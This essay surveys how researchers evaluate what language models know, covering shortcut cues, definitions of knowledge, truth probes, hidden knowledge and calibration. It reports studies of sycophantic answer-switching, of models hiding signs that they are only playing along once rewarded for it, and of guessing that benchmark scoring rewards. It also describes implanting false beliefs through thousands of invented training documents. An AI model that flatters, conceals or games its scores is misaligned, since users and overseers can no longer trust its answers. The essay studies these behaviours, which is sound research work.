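In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Hans appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not cheating, and Hans also answered questions from other people. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with questions whose answers nobody present knew.

Pfungst tested reading by holding up number cards that only the horse could see. Hans tapped the right number on 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner also knew the number, Hans was right on 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that no one could blame the failures on tiredness or a bad day.

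Pfungst then looked for the cue Hans was using. With large blinders on, Hans was right 6% of the time when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. Pfungst eventually noticed that people leaned forward a little after asking a question and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. By making these movements on purpose, he could get Hans to tap any number.

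An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had misled several observers. In 39 of those 108 trials no one could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right on 72% of them. Anyone who counted these as trials on which he couldn't see would have concluded that he didn't need to, which is why a control must remove the cue to be useful.

Hans was remarkably good at reading movements that most people never noticed, but he was not doing arithmetic. For a language model, the cue may be a phrase that usually goes with the right option, or a question that appeared in the training text with its answer. The way people chose the questions may also provide a cue. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it does not show how well a model would do with larger numbers.

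### Failing for the wrong reason

Pfungst's experiments are a warning against crediting a subject with an ability it lacks. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers guard against this error with models much more readily than against the opposite one, missing an ability the model has. Psychologists allow for both errors when they test people, because a student without the ability may pass by cheating and one who has it may panic and fail.

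One experiment they cite, by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, tested grammar in two ways. In the first, the researchers showed a model a pair of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to reply with the number of the better one. In the second, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results, since a model may track grammar well without being good at the extra task of answering questions about it. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about base models, which may fail a false-belief test because they don't reply in the required format, even when they give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

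A comparison may also test people and models under unequal conditions. In a study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

It isn't always obvious which difficulties are extra. Models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. As with the letters in "strawberry", researchers can test this explanation, here by giving the model a way to run code.

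Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's success because its method is not human. A model that adds by a method no person uses can still add, provided that the method works for new numbers. Block's argument is compatible with this because it counts only against stored answers. The human standard also needs checking. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to researchers who expect near-perfect grammar from a model but excuse people's mistakes.

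### How much should a pass count?

A result is most convincing when the researchers have named a rival explanation and found a case where it predicts something different. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) did this for experiments in which models reported that someone had altered their activations. A model that only detected something unusual would have given the same reports, so they added trials in which only the prompt was unusual. Tests of understanding can distinguish understanding from rival explanations by using questions that only someone who had grasped the concept would answer correctly.

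The material should also be absent from the model's training text. This is hard to guarantee, because Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams. The result should hold when the questions are reworded. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest asking each question in several forms and sampling several answers to each, much as psychologists give the same item to many people. Finally, researchers can deliberately change the suspected cause of an answer inside the model, as Pfungst did when he moved his head on purpose. A lookup table would have no representation of what the friend believes, but if a model uses one to answer the Smarties question, changing it should change the answer in a predictable way.

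A small calculation shows how much a good control can matter. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a model either can track a character's beliefs or relies on a shortcut, which is to say "sweets" whenever a story resembles the famous one. Before any test we give the first possibility a probability of 0.3, so the odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule says how a pass changes them:

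$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{capacity})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

On the ordinary story, a model with the capacity passes with probability 0.9, and one with the shortcut passes with probability 0.6. A pass multiplies the odds that the model has the capacity by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which brings them to 0.64. The probability rises only from about 0.3 to about 0.39, so we learn very little from a correct answer.

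Now suppose the box in the story is transparent. The friend can see the pencil, so "sweets" is wrong, and the shortcut's pass rate drops to 0.1. If we start again from a probability of 0.3, a pass multiplies the odds by 9, raising them to 3.86, or a probability of about 0.79.

An unrelated obstacle makes both a pass and a failure weaker evidence. If a confusing answer format makes a capable model fail half the time, a pass on the transparent-box story raises the probability only to about 0.68, and a failure lowers it only to 0.19 instead of about 0.05.

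A model with a shortcut for one transparent-box story probably has it for all of them, so passing ten more would not multiply the odds by 9 ten times over. The control may also become less informative once the story is well known, because later models may have been trained on it and its answer. If that raises the shortcut's pass rate to 0.8, a pass raises the probability from 0.3 to only about 0.33.

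## When does a language model know a fact?

Early tests of factual knowledge gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and credited it with the fact if "Berlin" came next. But the same model might continue "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg", and then it is unclear whether it knows the capital. Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition of knowledge that would settle such cases. *Beyond Questions* (2026) defines a model's knowledge by its output, and presents this as one of several possible choices.

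*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and restates each for language models. It tests three of them on the chat version of Llama-3-8B, using the single fact that platypuses are mammals.

### Five definitions and one fact

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief. This seems to let in lucky guesses, but Sartwell replies that a guess isn't a belief, because a belief has to fit into a system of other beliefs. In Fierro and colleagues' version, a model $M$ believes a statement $p$ if it has high confidence in $p$ compared with the alternatives. It believes⁺ $p$ if it also believes everything that follows from $p$ and believes nothing that implies $p$ is false. Then

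$$M \text{ knows } p \iff p \text{ is true} \;\wedge\; M \text{ believes}^+\, p$$

The test is to ask the model about the fact, its consequences, and statements that would contradict it. Llama answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so on this definition Llama does not know that they are.

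That verdict looks too harsh. Many people who know that the platypus is a mammal would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that almost none do. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If they did, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem.

The traditional definition asks for less coherence but adds a justification:

$$M \text{ knows } p \iff p \text{ is true} \;\wedge\; M \text{ believes } p \;\wedge\; M \text{ has a justification for } p$$

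Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that researchers can trace the belief to a training text that states $p$, or to sound reasoning that leads to it. When they asked Llama to explain its answer step by step, it listed warm blood, fur and milk, and said that platypuses belong to a group of egg-laying mammals. Fierro and colleagues checked the steps and concluded that Llama knows the fact. However, a model can pass this test by writing a good explanation that played no part in its original answer.

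Timothy Williamson argues that nobody can analyse knowledge into belief plus something else, because knowledge is the more basic notion. Fierro and colleagues' version is short:

$$M \text{ knows } p \iff p \text{ is in } M\text{'s knowledge bank}$$

If the bank is whatever the model outputs, Llama knows that platypuses are mammals. But Llama also wrote that platypuses "do not have hair", only fur, so it would know that too, even though the claim is false. If the bank is a separate component inside the model, someone has to find it before checking what it contains, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found it.

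For Linda Zagzebski, knowledge is belief that comes from intellectual virtue, which aims at truth:

$$M \text{ knows } p \iff p \text{ is true} \;\wedge\; M \text{ believes } p \;\wedge\; \text{only truthfulness motivates the belief}$$

To test this for the platypus, researchers could trace Llama's answer to its training texts and check whether the model distinguishes reliable texts from unreliable ones. They could also look for an internal difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. Fierro and colleagues proposed both tests but ran neither, so the platypus result is still open. Whatever the tests show, the word "only" is a problem, because a pupil who learns about platypuses to impress her teacher still knows that they are mammals.

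J. L. Austin's definition is practical. Knowledge is belief that leads to further correct and relevant assertions. If $q$ stands for a relevant consequence of $p$, and both are true, a rough version is

$$M \text{ knows } p \iff M \text{ believes } p \;\wedge\; P(M \text{ believes } q \mid p \Rightarrow q) > 0.95$$

Llama passes under this definition, because its belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right for nearly all mammals and so will rarely lead to a wrong prediction. But the result depends heavily on which consequences count as relevant, and in a quiz about egg-laying animals this belief would matter a great deal. The definition also gives the wrong result for the pupil who recites Pythagoras's theorem on her teacher's authority, since she knows that the theorem is true but can't draw the consequences.

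So the same few answers about platypuses count as knowledge if we require justified belief or useful prediction, but not if we require full coherence.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated, from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely), their agreement with statements about what it takes to know this. The table counts ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

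| Knowledge is ... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| basic, of its own kind | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that predicts well | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The questionnaire omitted the requirement that a believer accept all the consequences of a belief, so the first row concerns a weaker definition than the one Llama failed to meet. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought models could have knowledge in theory. These are volunteers' opinions from 2024, about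 much weaker models than today's.

### Luck and justification

A man sees a dog that looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. A real sheep is standing out of sight behind the dog, so his belief is true. He also has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows there is a sheep in the field. Examples like this are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used them in 1963 to argue against the traditional definition of knowledge.

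A model's belief can meet the traditional definition of knowledge even if it is true only by luck. Suppose an editing mistake put a description of the otter on the only page about platypuses in the model's training text, and the description ends by concluding that the platypus is a mammal. The model learns the conclusion and can repeat the reasons. It is right only because otters are mammals too. If the editor had pasted in a description of a duck, the model would believe that platypuses are birds. The belief that platypuses are mammals still meets the traditional definition, because researchers can trace it to a text that plainly states the fact. They would have to read that text critically to notice the luck, and *LUMOS* (2026) points out that tests of knowledge rarely consider what a model saw in training.

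A reliability account replaces the justification requirement with the requirement that a true belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This suits language models because it doesn't require them to have motives, and researchers can measure reliability by asking many similar questions. But it is hard to tell which process produced an answer. If Llama says that a platypus is a mammal, it may have recalled a fact about platypuses, or it may call every furry animal a mammal, and those two processes are not equally reliable. We usually can't settle this for a person, but researchers can sometimes rule out one process in a model. For example, Eden Biran and colleagues discarded facts that a model could still predict without a critical part of the question, since it was probably guessing them.

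### Rewording and reversal

If knowledge should not depend on luck in how someone asks, a model that knows a fact should answer several questions about it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, build this into their definitions. A model *encodes* a fact $f$ if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles the training text. It *knows* the fact if it can answer every question in a set that varies the wording and the direction. With $g(q)$ for the share of correct answers to question $q$,

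$$\text{encodes } f: \;\exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{knows } f: \;\forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E_f$ contains the two tasks that imitate the training text and $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, they gave a model the article up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue. They tested 13 models, with eight responses to each question.

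GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. The failures were concentrated among obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63% of those it encoded, compared with 85% for popular pages. A wrong answer from a strong model is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing from its weights.

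Surprisingly, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. But these tests compared whole sets of answers, so a model could still get one fact right only in the first wording and another only in the second. The Berlin and Hamburg problem may have become rarer, but this result doesn't show that it has disappeared.

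In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. They called this the "reversal curse". For example, a model might be able to answer where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Many researchers concluded that the model had learned the link in one direction only.

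The effect is weaker in current models but has not disappeared. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank to two points. On multiple-choice versions, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

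The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish this. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model list several bands and check each one. It's also doubtful that failing in the reverse direction counts against knowing the fact. Most people find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but they still know it. Similarly, someone who can't name the band when given the club may still know where Oasis first played.

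### How models respond to evidence

On a Bayesian view, belief comes in degrees, and a believer should adjust them to the evidence. Evidence $E$ supports a hypothesis $H$ if it makes $H$ more probable given what one already knows, $\theta$:

$$P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$$

If $E$ is irrelevant, the two probabilities should be equal. Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both old models by now. They gave a model a question and a passage of evidence, and recorded its answer and confidence.

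On science questions, good evidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.94 and its accuracy from 67% to 84%, as it should. But a passage from a different question, which should have changed nothing, lowered confidence to 0.71 and accuracy to 53%. When the passage made false statements, accuracy dropped to 57% while confidence hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, false working raised confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, although accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o did somewhat better, and lowered its confidence significantly when the evidence was false.

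The mathematics result may not be irrational, because a model states its confidence in whatever answer it gives after reading. If GPT-3.5 mistakenly treated the false working as reliable and changed its answer, Bayes' rule would predict greater confidence in the new answer. The effect of irrelevant passages is harder to justify.

Kim and colleagues also wrote passages that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. With these passages, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose to 85%, as high as with good evidence, while its confidence stayed close to its level with no evidence. They count this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence, which seems a little severe, because a hesitant friend's answer is still some evidence. But many of the model's correct answers presumably came from somebody else's lucky guess, and a test that measures only accuracy would count them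 as knowledge.

### Facts implanted by training

Entailment is a more demanding test than rewording. If a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, we would expect it to say that he lives in or near Miami. Researchers can study this by giving a model a new belief and then looking for its consequences. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Although a model can't know a false claim, it can believe one, and here the experimenters know where the belief came from.

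They tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to accept a false claim. They argued for the claim in the prompt, altered the weights that encode the original fact, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. Then they ran three kinds of test. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the claim indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, or had another model argue with it over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the claim as it represents true statements.

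Altering the weights directly produced inconsistent results at best. Prompted models applied the claim well but often dropped it when challenged. Models trained on the documents usually applied the claim and defended it, sometimes trying to persuade the challenger. Having a model reason for longer made little difference. Models trained on the documents were less consistent when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. It is hard to give a simple yes or no answer to whether this model believes the law.

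In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 true facts, which comes close to creating a Gettier case. A model may hold such a belief firmly and support it with details, but the belief comes from invented documents, and the same procedure could have implanted the opposite. On a reliability account, whether the model knows these facts depends a good deal on who chose them and how.

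Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one small model to accept any claim in a marked place in its prompt. They count an answer as showing belief only if the model acts on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims new to it, the model did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 other claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. Under pressure, the trained model abandoned its beliefs more easily than a model trained on documents about one claim.

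They then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and it mentioned the prompt less often. As they acknowledge, this made their measure less trustworthy. A model may learn to stop showing signs that it is only playing along, and its score would then rise just as if it had come to believe the claim.

### Does anything inside work as a belief?

Because a model can act as if something were true without believing it, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think we should look at its activations. They propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

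- Accuracy: where we would expect a capable model to have true beliefs, the states should mostly be right.
- Coherence: the states should roughly obey logic and the rules of probability, and should survive rewording. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
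- Use: the model should rely on the states in producing its output. If it recommends an umbrella because it represents umbrellas as keeping people dry, then pushing that representation towards "false" should lead it to recommend something worse.

The early truth probes each relied on a single standard. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy and got high scores, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some negated sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues instead used coherence, looking for something in the activations that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. This method doesn't need statements labelled true or false, but properties other than truth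 can fit the same pattern. For example, "most Westerners believe this" also roughly flips when a statement is negated.

This is a serious objection to truth probes in general. Researchers have to train them on settled facts, which also tend to be easy to verify online and widely accepted. A probe may have learned any of these properties, and more examples of the same kind won't show which. *GRADE* (2026) gives a simple example of a misleading difference in activations. The activations separated clearly by whether the prompt contained retrieved documents, but not by whether the answer was correct.

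*Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. Probes that read a different model's activations did about as well as probes that read the model's own. Much of what such a probe detects may therefore be a feature of the question, such as its difficulty, rather than anything the model believes. However, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, but none in mathematics.

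### Truth directions in 2026

Evidence on uniformity and use has improved since Herrmann and Levinstein wrote. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction (for example, that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor). Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others.

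Probes trained on fewer kinds of examples worked badly on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a question, asked it again after a user had claimed expertise and suggested a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. The probes scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them, so the activations do contain a general truth direction that the other probes had missed.

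Ying and colleagues then steered the model along the directions they had found. Steering along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, but steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So the most uniform direction seems to fail the standard of use, and the directions the model does use are not uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this outcome. A model that tracks different kinds of truth separately would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that works as belief.

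Other recent results count against a single, stable truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalised much worse to statements that took a few more steps of computation to judge, even within the same subject. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This mostly happened to claims the conversation was about, while representations of general information remained stable. A model should change in this way when given a good argument, but it might show the same change when it has taken on a role, and the probe does not distinguish the two.

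The implanted facts illustrate the problem. Slocum and colleagues found that a standard truth probe classified most false claims as true after the prompt had asserted them, yet the same models often abandoned those claims when challenged. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from the invented documents. Even when the probe detected a false claim, that does not show that the model disbelieved it. The probe may have picked up other traces of the invented documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

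### Knowledge that never reaches the output

Sometimes a model's activations favour the right answer while its output favours a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and give it a precise definition. Take a question $q$ and form the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. Let $S$ be any method that uses the model to score answers. Then the model's knowledge, relative to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

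$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over different wordings of the question gives $K$, the model's knowledge of the fact. External methods may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while internal methods may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of $n$ facts if some internal method $T$ beats every external one by more than a small margin $\Delta$:

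$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i; T) \;>\; \max_{S \text{ external}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i; S) \;+\; \Delta$$

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, so $K_q = 0.375$. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and a probe on its activations got all eight.

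Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for three models with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. They always found more knowledge with the probe than with any of the three external methods they tried. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

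The difficulty of a question can't explain this result, because the probe ranks answers to the same question. The probe could still be responding to something else that correlates with correct answers. The definition also requires the internal method to beat every external one. The study tested only three, and a better prompt or scoring method might bring out what they missed.

A model that gets a question wrong can often answer it with a little help. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, while a random first token made accuracy worse. Some of these corrections may be good guesses, because the right token also narrows down the possibilities. But the models continued more confidently from correct first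 tokens than from wrong ones that fitted the same type of answer and to which they had given equal probability. They also solved most of the corrected questions without a hint when they could reason first.

It seems fair to say that a model knew those answers, much as we say a person knows a name that is on the tip of her tongue. The Volvo case is less clear. The information in Gemma's activations did not guide its answer, so it fails the standard of use, at least for this question. The person would also probably recognise the name on hearing it, but when Gemma was asked whether each answer was right, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability, 0.98.

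## Can a language model tell what it knows from what it does not?

Nobody could use Gemma's confidence to tell its right answers about the Volvo B58 from its wrong ones. Before deciding whether models do better in general, we need to distinguish two ways confidence can be good or bad.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The confidence may be a number the model writes, or the probability it gives to a token such as "True". The table shows results for a hypothetical model that answered 300 questions.

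| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 2 points |
| 70% | 100 | 67 | 3 points |
| 90% | 100 | 91 | 1 point |

The average gap is called the expected calibration error. For $N$ equally large groups of answers, with average confidence $x_i$ and accuracy $y_i$, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - x_i|$$

Here it is 2 points, so the model is well calibrated.

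Suppose a second model gives the same 300 answers but reports 70% confidence every time. It gets 210 right, which is 70%, so its calibration error is zero. But because its confidence is the same for every answer, a reader can't use it to decide which answers to check.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) captures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first model scores 0.71 and the second scores 0.5. If the first model halved all its confidences, its AUROC would still be 0.71 because the order of the answers would not change, but its calibration error would rise to 35 points.

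In real results, too, a method can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared ways of predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B had written a correct database query. One of them ranked the queries well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but had a calibration error of 35 points. This kind of error is often easy to fix by rescaling the confidence scores, but rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when a model gives both the same confidence.

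### The probability that an answer is true, and the probability of knowing it

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for much of the research on this question. It studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, accuracy and calibration got worse. The models were apparently better at comparing the options than at judging each one separately.

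Kadavath and colleagues defined P(True) to test whether a model can judge its own answers. The model answers a question, then sees its answer and chooses between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts also helped on short questions.

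Their second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated before the model gives one. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone, using a small added output. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other kinds of task, the AUROC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic to 0.61 for supplying the last word of a passage, and calibration was often poor.

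P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho. But P(IK) predicts how often the model answers correctly, which is only a rough stand-in for knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number (such as 4 or 15) between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

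These were mostly base models. An assistant that had been through post-training looked badly calibrated, probably because this training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Dividing the model's scores by 2.5 before the softmax, which spreads the probabilities out again, largely fixed the problem on three tests. But chatbot users usually see only what the model writes, not these probabilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reports from earlier research that the confidence models express in writing tends to be too high, across companies and prompts.

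Being right more often does not seem to make a model's confidence more informative. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that models differed greatly in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and that accuracy did not predict which models did this better. An earlier version of the study reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers corrected their grading, which had unfairly marked down the wordiest model.

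### Familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, examined the internals of two small Gemma 2 models to find what makes a model answer or decline. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. For example, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

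Steering showed that these features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The features also influence the attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name. The unknown-name feature makes these heads attend to the name less.

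Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to the new behaviour of declining to answer. The signal had less influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the features shifted its answer only slightly.

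Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which declining is the default. Features that favour declining become active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the features for familiar names suppress the default, and the model answers. Michael Batkin is an unfamiliar name, so the default stays in place and the model says that it can't answer. Artificially activating the familiar-name features makes the model name a sport, sometimes chess, for Batkin as well.

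The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention. So recognising a name can switch off the default even when the model lacks the particular fact. A person who has heard of Karpathy and knows roughly what he works on might bluff for the same reason.

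This explains only part of the behaviour. In both Gemma and Claude, the researchers had to change the features' activity a great deal to get clear effects, and activating Claude's unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Errors about familiar names must also be detectable from other features. Ferrando and colleagues found one, active just before the answer, that separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about things nobody has established or disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

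### Why guessing pays

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A reader could tell that the model was unsure only by comparing the answers.

They argue that pretraining makes some errors of this kind unavoidable, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Suppose we use a base model to judge whether statements are valid, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the model rarely produced errors, it would also be a good judge. So if nobody could judge certain statements reliably from the training text, the model must sometimes produce false ones. With $V$ for the set of valid statements and $E$ for the set of plausible errors,

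$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{misjudgment rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The misjudgment rate is measured on an equal mixture of valid statements and errors, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining should make small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. There are also 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes $|V|/|E|$ very small. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

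A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be bad at predicting text. Post-training could teach a model to say it when appropriate. Kalai and colleagues think this happens too rarely because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns zero, so even a one-in-365 guess is worth making. If a wrong answer costs a point, the expected score becomes

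$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

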